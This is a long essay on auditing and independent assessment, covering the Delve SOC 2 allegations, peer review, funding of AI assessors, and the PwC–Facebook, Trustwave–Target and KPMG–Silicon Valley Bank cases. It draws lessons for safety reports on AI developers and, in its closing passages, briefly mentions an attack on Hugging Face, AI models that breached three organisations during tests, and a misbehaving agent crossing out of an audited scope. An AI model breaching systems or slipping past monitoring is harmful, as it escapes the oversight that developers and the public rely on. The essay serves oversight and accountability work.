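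The auditor could also examine the evaluators' access. If a company promises to redact only narrow categories of information, each redaction is an instance of a control, with a request, a category and a decision. The auditor could read the removed passages in confidence, check whether each one fits its category, and report the exceptions. Readers still would not learn what the company removed, but they would no longer have to take its word that it kept to the agreed categories.

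## Choosing and checking the assessor

A yearly auditor or an embedded evaluator is worth hiring only if she understands the work and is independent enough to report bad news. The company can check both before hiring her, but customers and regulators who read her report have to check again, usually with less information.

### What to check, and in what order

Competence comes first, because an honest auditor who doesn't understand the system will still miss things. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* advises companies to ask about an audit firm's size, capacity, experience and references. For example, a hypothetical firm with four qualified people, each working 220 days a year, that signs 400 reports a year has 2.2 working days per report, which is barely enough to read the evidence. To audit a safety framework, the firm would also need someone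 who knows how tests for dangerous capabilities go wrong.

Only a licensed firm of certified public accountants can issue a SOC 2 report. State boards of accountancy grant the licences and can suspend them. According to SOC 2 Auditors, an anonymous website for buyers, AICPA membership is voluntary and separate from licensing, so a membership logo does not prove that a firm has a licence. A reader can look up the licence number with the state board.

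An independent auditor must design her own tests and reach her own conclusions. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests getting written confirmation of this and asking any software vendor involved what the auditor sees and when.

The company under audit normally pays for a SOC 2 report, so a reader mainly wants to know how much income the auditor would lose by upsetting that company. The auditor would lose more if she also sold the company consulting, or if a software vendor sent her most of her clients. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (April 2026) warned that business arrangements with vendors of SOC 2 tools can raise "significant threats" to compliance with AICPA's code of conduct. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends choosing the auditor before the software, which makes it harder for a vendor to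 influence the choice of auditor.

The last two things to check are what other accountants found when they reviewed the auditor's past work and whether her reports look copied. A director at Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that with some firms you could compare any five reports and find that only the client's logo differed.

### The Delve allegations

That article appeared in February 2026. A month later, in *Delve*, the anonymous author DeepDelver (2026) accused the startup Delve of producing such reports in bulk. Delve sold software that helped companies get SOC 2 reports and other certificates. DeepDelver claimed to work for one of Delve's customers and analysed draft reports that had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

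Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 contained the same oddly worded sentence about security scanning. All 259 Type II reports had the same tests and conclusions, including a sentence with the same missing verb. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had supplied a description of its system. DeepDelver alleged that Delve wrote the conclusions and that audit firms signed them without doing the work.

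The shared sentence proves little by itself, since many companies start from templates, but the shared results are much harder to explain. Every Type II report stated that no customer had left during the period, so the auditor could not test whether the company deleted former customers' data. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%, assuming independence. The reports also all stated that there had been no security incidents or significant changes in staff roles.

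Delve denied the allegations. According to IANS, it said that independent auditors were responsible for the opinions, the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates, and customers could choose their own auditors. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that the chief executive blamed a "targeted cyberattack" by someone who had bought the product under false pretences, and called the posts a mix of fabrication and out-of-context data. He also conceded that the company "grew too fast" and fell short of its own standard, offered customers free new audits, and announced a new network of auditors.

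These replies do not explain why 259 sets of conclusions matched. If the auditors wrote the conclusions, they have to explain the match. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the published reports and found no difference except a digital signature, but nobody seems to have published an independent examination of the files.

Investors reacted faster than any official body. The startup accelerator Y Combinator parted ways with Delve. Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in the company, deleted posts about it and later restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers announced they were moving to rival platforms.

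The courts have not ruled on the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action that names Delve as a defendant along with the recruiting company Mercor and another Mercor vendor, LiteLLM. The suit alleges negligence in protecting personal data, so a court could decide it without settling whether the audit reports were genuine. No state board seems to have announced action against the audit firms.

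The table shows what each check might have revealed if DeepDelver's account is accurate.

| Check | What it might have revealed | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Two firms handled nearly all of Delve's recent customers | Anyone who asked a firm how many reports it signed |
| Licence | One draft had one firm's cover and another firm's licence number | The customer named in the draft |
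| Independence | The conclusions were there before the customer described its system | Delve's customers, who received the drafts |
| Who pays | The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certificate and a 200-hour break-in test included | Delve's customers |
| Other business | The auditors got their clients through Delve | Delve's customers, and readers who asked |
| Peer review | Probably nothing, if the reviewer opened only one file | Anyone |
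| Copied work | The same results in reports on different companies | Anyone with two of the reports |

The price alone should have raised doubts, because $6,000 for a 200-hour test leaves at most $30 an hour for labor, which is very little for skilled work.

Comparing reports would have been the most convincing check, but companies share SOC 2 reports under non-disclosure agreements, so few readers hold two from the same source. A reader with only one report could still have noticed that its description would fit almost any software company, or that the result for a control on buying cyber insurance was about whether there had been any incidents. One company's report listed all five SOC 2 categories as covered, although the auditor had tested only security. A reader could have caught that just by comparing the first pages with the table of tests.

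A better auditor would not have solved every problem. DeepDelver thought the auditor of Lovable, an AI startup, had done its own tests, but the report still contained Delve's template text, including claims about security measures the auditor had not tested.

### Who reviews the auditors

American accounting firms that issue such reports generally have to undergo peer review, usually every three years. Another accounting firm, which the firm under review normally chooses and pays, examines a sample of its work. The result is a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. SOC 2 Auditors' *How Does AICPA Peer Review Affect SOC 2 Audit Firm Quality?* claims that most buyers check only that a firm has enrolled. They should also read the result and find out whether the reviewer looked at any SOC 2 work, because a firm could pass based on its other engagements.

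Copied reports are a weak spot for this system because a copied report can look good until someone compares it with another. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who finds implausibly short timelines or other warning signs may now pick several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. If the reviewer finds identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests, they will probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning that they did not follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm may then get a worse grade and have to let an outsider review its finished work.

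This would probably have caught the reports in the leak, but only at the firm's next review. Since 1 June 2026, AICPA staff have also planned to contact reviewers early when a firm does SOC 2 work, and an expert rechecks some of the reviews.

The AICPA does not seem to have published how many SOC 2 engagements its reviewers have found nonconforming, so outsiders can't tell how common bad work is. The New York State Education Department (2026), whose committee oversees peer review in the state, found that information in the AICPA's system was late and in some cases inaccurate. The committee also referred significantly more cases for possible discipline in 2025, after new rules gave it more power.

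Auditors of listed companies face a stricter regime under the PCAOB, which doesn't inspect SOC 2 work. The PCAOB uses its own inspectors instead of rival firms, publishes its findings on each firm, and can fine or bar firms. PCAOB inspections in 2025 found significantly fewer audits with too little evidence than in 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

Inspection also achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, describes the audit firm BF Borgers, where PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they examined. He writes that the firm faced minimal consequences for years, until the Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with fabricating audit documents in a case covering more than 1,500 filings. An oversight body for AI auditors would need the power to inspect a firm and to stop it from signing reports after a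 result like that.

### Who pays, and what could replace it

An auditor whose client can replace her next year has a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives pushed findings towards what management wanted. They also describe the case of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

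Assessors may have ties to an AI company besides fees. Those who used to work there may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope for a job there. The checks on independence should therefore cover each member of the team as well as the firm.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million when they wrote. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second-level engagement costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution would pay for several audits a year.

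The fund would break the link between one company's money and one assessor's opinion. It would protect less against pressure from the whole industry, because the developers could all reduce their contributions if they disliked the results. The plan relies on voluntary founding members, so a law or a contract would have to make the payments compulsory. Rotation also has a drawback, since a new team needs months to learn a developer's systems.

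### Assessors of AI developers

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, and Anthropic pays for its work. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 and have had a joint business group since then, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that condition. It may do careful work, but a critical report could put the rest of the partnership at risk, and a favourable report would convince fewer readers. For the same reason, American rules generally forbid a listed company's auditor to go into business with it.

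Anthropic has been fairly open about the problem. CNBC (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was paying because the work was important and urgent, and that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Until then, Accenture could at least publish its earnings from the partnership alongside its findings.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement. METR therefore had no fee as a reason to be lenient, though it still needs the companies to give it access. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 assessment, with METR approving the final text.

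An assessor can refuse payment from developers only if it has other funding. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and has already placed six people at Anthropic. Placing six at each of the six companies that joined the White House accord would take 36 people, leaving fewer than 14 to build tests and review risk reports. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that raised $40 million the same month, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year. Funding is growing faster than organizations can train evaluators, so a developer that wants to replace an unsuitable assessor may struggle to find another.

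Several governments want to decide who qualifies as an assessor. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in 2025 that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive told CNBC that without such oversight, assessors who depend on the developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping". Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill in July 2026 that includes the idea.

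California went further in September, when its governor signed two bills. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed them. A registry makes it easier to check that an assessor exists and has the status it claims, but its value depends on what auditors must prove to be listed and what gets them removed. SOC 2 auditors already need a licence, but if DeepDelver is right, that did not stop a licensed firm from signing hundreds of copied reports. California should therefore compare registered auditors' reports with one another and publish the names of the auditors it removes.

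## Clean reports that missed a failure

A licensed, independent auditor can carry out every test she describes and still sign a favourable report while something is going badly wrong. In 2017 PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reported favourably on Facebook's privacy programme. PwC had also certified DigiNotar before its break-in. In 2013 the security firm Trustwave certified the retailer Target about ten weeks before thieves began copying its customers' cards. In 2023 KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed. None of these cases involved copied reports like those DeepDelver attributed to Delve.

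### PwC and Facebook

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and hire an outside firm to assess it every two years for 20 years. PwC did the first three assessments, and all three were favourable. The third covered the two years to 11 February 2017. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes PwC's opinion that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" throughout that period.

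By then, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had held data on about 30 million American Facebook users for nearly two years. The dates below come mainly from the American securities regulator's complaint against Facebook (SEC, 2019).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer 2014 to May 2015 | A researcher collects data through a personality quiz on Facebook and passes it to Cambridge Analytica, against Facebook's rules |
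| 12 February 2015 | PwC's third period begins |
| 11 December 2015 | The Guardian reports the arrangement, and within days both parties confirm to Facebook that personality scores changed hands |
| June 2016 | The researcher admits that he also handed over names, birthdays and other data |
| 11 February 2017 | PwC's third period ends |
| 12 April 2017 | PwC dates its report |
| 16 March 2018 | Facebook publicly acknowledges what it had known since 2015 |

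The transfers therefore spanned PwC's second and third periods. According to the SEC, more than 30 Facebook employees learned of the breach, including senior managers in the legal and privacy groups.

PwC's method helps explain how its report could still be favourable. Facebook's management wrote an assertion about its privacy programme, and PwC examined it against "Company-specific" criteria (PwC, 2018, a copy of the third report released under freedom of information law). Facebook (2015) told the FTC that the programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC tested the controls by asking staff, watching them work and inspecting records. If no control required Facebook to find out what developers did with the data they collected, PwC had nothing to test on that point.

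Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, criticised this approach in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (April 2018). She argues that companies under such orders usually get into trouble over things they have overlooked, which an assessment built on management's assertions will rarely uncover. She quotes a security expert who compares the arrangement to a high jumper designing his own bar. Gray sometimes writes as if relying on management's assertions were the whole problem, but a SOC 2 examination also starts from an assertion. The bigger difference is that companies cannot write their own criteria for SOC 2. The AICPA had published detailed privacy criteria by then, but Gray found that Facebook's checklist did not resemble them at all.

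In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC tested Facebook's arrangements for letting two phone makers, Microsoft and BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, retrieve users' data. It found "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether these companies followed its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that Facebook then changed the control to require only that manufacturers agree to the data policy, not that Facebook check their compliance, and that PwC found no exceptions in the next two assessments. The public could not have noticed, because the warning was missing from the copy that the FTC released, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*.

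Google was also under an FTC order when PwC reported in 2012 that it had a comprehensive privacy programme. That same year, the FTC took action against the company for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, which a newspaper had exposed. Gray notes that the public copy of the assessment doesn't mention the Safari practice, although it happened during the period PwC examined.

Facebook called the 2013 finding an exception within a positive assessment. In a 2015 letter to Facebook meant for the FTC, PwC explained that it had left out acquired companies that still ran independently because the order required a privacy programme only for Facebook. On the broader criticism, PwC appeared to concede to The New York Times that an assessment, in which the company sets the standard, differs from an audit, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

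Another defence is that the researcher broke Facebook's rules after the data had left its systems, and reasonable assurance doesn't guarantee that no developer will cheat. This is fair for the first half of 2015 but much weaker after December 2015, when a national newspaper had published the story and Facebook's staff had confirmed it. The public copies of the reports are heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether PwC asked about the incident and judged it immaterial or never considered it.

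Running the same 61 tests every week would probably have produced only more passes. An event-triggered review would have helped more. The Guardian's article appeared 488 days before the date on PwC's report, so an assessor required to review any confirmed misuse of data could have reported on this case in early 2016.

### What the FTC changed in 2019

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which a court approved in April 2020. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. The new order deals with several of the weaknesses above:

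- The assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and must not rely primarily on what management asserts, according to the FTC.
- Facebook must not mislead the assessor, and must give it all relevant information on privacy.
- Only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor, which reports to the committee every quarter.
- The programme also covers WhatsApp and Instagram.
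- Facebook must report incidents to the assessor and the FTC.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) defines an incident as an outside party's confirmed misuse of the data of 500 or more users. That definition would easily have covered Cambridge Analytica.

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering six months. Protiviti stated that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions, and it reported "gaps and weaknesses". It also thought that the key foundations of an effective programme were in place, although their maturity varied. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Michel Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, wrote that the agreement had improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy. But in May 2023 the FTC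 alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the order, and cited the assessor's findings, as Appel (2023) reported in Compliance Week.

The contrast with PwC's three favourable reports suggests that the new rules mattered, but the assessor, the scope and Facebook's programme had also changed. The public learned little more than before because, according to MLex, Facebook and the FTC redacted the specific gaps from the released copy. Even with a better assessment, the FTC took about a year and a half from Protti's announcement to make its allegations.

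### Trustwave and Target

Shops that accept payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and large ones need an outside assessment of their compliance every year. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told the Senate in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy* (2014) that Trustwave certified Target as compliant on 20 September 2013 and that thieves took card data from 27 November to 18 December. The thieves got the details of about 40 million cards and partial personal data on up to 70 million people.

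The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press accounts and expert analyses, so some details are uncertain. The attackers sent infected emails to a refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing. They used the contractor's password to enter the network on 12 November, 53 days after the certificate. They then moved from the less sensitive parts of the network to the cash registers and installed software that copied card details as customers paid.

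Target's monitoring software sent urgent alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed a program to send the data out, and again around 2 December, when they updated it. Target's security team did not react and had not allowed the software to delete such programs automatically. Staff may have taken the alerts for false alarms, since at least one had only a generic name. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December.

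The certificate also covered only what Target described to investors as "the portion of our network that handles payment card information." The billing system that the contractor used was outside that portion, so the separation between the two was crucial. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a news site on computer crime, obtained a confidential report by Verizon, which Target had hired days after the theft to probe its network. Verizon found that nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store. Under the card standard, an assessor who examines only part of a network has to check that that part is properly separated from the rest. Verizon's test cannot show whether the separation broke down between September and December or Trustwave missed a weakness that was already there.

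Two banks sued Trustwave in March 2014 but soon dropped the case. Trustwave's chief executive replied in an open letter that his firm had neither monitored Target's network nor processed its card data. That reasonably answers the claim that Trustwave should have seen the attack, but it doesn't address whether the September assessment was right. In 2009 a Visa executive gave the card companies' own defence, that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. But if investigators always find some lapse after a breach, the certificate can never be proved wrong, and a reader has little reason to rely on it.

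Critics of the card standard sometimes overstate their case too. Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, described Target as the latest of several companies to suffer a breach less than a year after passing an inspection. Because inspections are yearly, nearly every company that keeps its certificate and gets hacked will have passed one within the past year. The list would be evidence against the standard only if certified companies were hacked as often as similar uncertified companies.

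Target already had continuous monitoring when the thieves struck, so more monitoring by the company would not have been enough, but continuous auditing might have been. An outside auditor's program could have listed every urgent alert that staff had left open for more than 24 hours. Based on the dates in the Senate report, it would have flagged the first one on 1 December, a day before the stolen data began to leave Target's network. Someone would still have had to read the list and act on it, but it would have been a short list of neglected alerts instead of the full stream.

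### KPMG and Silicon Valley Bank

On 24 February 2023, KPMG issued clean opinions on the 2022 accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company and on the company's controls over financial reporting. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rise, older bonds lose value because buyers can get a better return on new ones. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80% of its face value once similar bonds pay 4%. Under American accounting rules, a bank that intends and is able to hold a bond until it matures can keep it in its accounts at roughly its original cost. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had $91.3 billion of bonds recorded this way, which would have sold for $76.2 billion. The $15.1 billion difference was nearly as large as the company's equity of about $16 billion.

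The bank stated the market value of the bonds in its accounts, so a careful reader could have done this subtraction. The bank was in danger only if it had to sell them. More than nine-tenths of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day.

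Paul Knopp, KPMG's American chief executive, stood by the audit and said the firm had to judge the facts available when it signed. The opinion covered accounts as of 31 December, 69 days before the bank closed, and the run came after KPMG had signed. A second defence is that KPMG had to decide only whether the accounts followed the rules, and accounts can follow the rules while showing a bank that could not survive a run.

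Both points are largely right, but auditors do have to look ahead a little. Under PCAOB standards, an auditor considers whether there is substantial doubt that the company can continue for up to a year after the date of the accounts. KPMG raised no such doubt. Under the same standards, an auditor's silence on this subject is not assurance that the company will survive, which few depositors would know. KPMG also had to accept that the bank was able to hold its bonds to maturity, although its deposits had fallen from $189 billion to $173 billion during 2022. Critics think the fall should have worried KPMG more. Two months before the run, auditors could probably have disagreed about whether the bank was able to hold the bonds.

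A daily audit using the same criteria would have made little difference, since the accounts would still have followed the rules on 8 March. Withdrawing the audit opinion that week might itself have started the run. The bank's supervisors already had much more frequent access than KPMG. The Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank, about three times the average for similar banks, and concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

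Different criteria might have helped. According to the same review, when the bank's own models showed that it was exceeding its risk limits, it changed the models' assumptions to make the risk look smaller. An auditor checking the bank's risk controls against limits and assumptions set in advance would have had a dated exception to report, but nobody had asked KPMG for an opinion on those controls.

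### Signs in an AI developer's report

The table matches each cause to something a reader could look for in a report on a safety framework. As far as the public record shows, none of the three failures happened because a sample missed a bad item, but auditors rarely publish which items they tested, so outsiders could seldom prove that a sample had missed one.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Sign to look for |
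|---|---|---|
| The scope left out the weak part | Target's certificate covered only the card network; PwC left out independently run companies | The report covers the customer product but not research computers, internal agents or contractors who have logins |
| The auditor relied on the company's word | Facebook, at least in part | Tests that consist of asking managers or reading policies; "no incidents" with no account of how the auditor checked |
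| The date had passed | Target, by 53 days; Silicon Valley Bank, by 69 | The period ended before the newest model came out or the latest serious incident |
| The criteria did not cover the risk | Silicon Valley Bank; Facebook's developers | The company wrote the criteria, or a control or threshold became easier after a bad result |
| An alarm sounded and nobody acted | Target | Tests of whether monitoring was switched on, with no figures on how quickly staff dealt with serious alerts |
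| The sample missed the event | Not shown in these cases | No sample size, or a small sample for a control where one failure could be grave |

Almost every report on an AI developer will show the third sign, which on its own is only a reason to ask for something more recent. Replacing a control with an easier one is more suspicious and harder to excuse. Suppose a developer promises to monitor the customers for whom it has switched off its biology safeguards, and the auditor finds little evidence that it does. The next year the control requires those customers to sign a usage policy, and the auditor finds no exceptions. A reader could spot the change in wording in a few minutes by comparing the two reports, but would see a clean result if she had only the second. Anyone who commissions such audits should therefore require a list of the controls that changed since the last audit, with the reasons.

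The scope sign takes more judgement, because every report has to leave something out. FedRAMP's reviewers could not get the documents they wanted about Microsoft's GCC High, but they knew what was missing. A reader who knows what a safety report excludes can ask whether an intruder or a misbehaving agent could get from the excluded part into the part the auditor tested. If so, the auditor should have tested the barrier between them and included that test in the report.

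Readers can also check a report without special access by listing the incidents that became public during the period and seeing what the auditor wrote about each. Major newspapers had covered both Cambridge Analytica and Google's dealings with Safari before PwC's reports on those periods came out. For 2026, a report on OpenAI's monitoring of its agents should discuss the attack on Hugging Face, and a report on Anthropic's should discuss the three organisations that its models breached during tests. The auditor may have good reasons for leaving her opinion unqualified, but she should give them.
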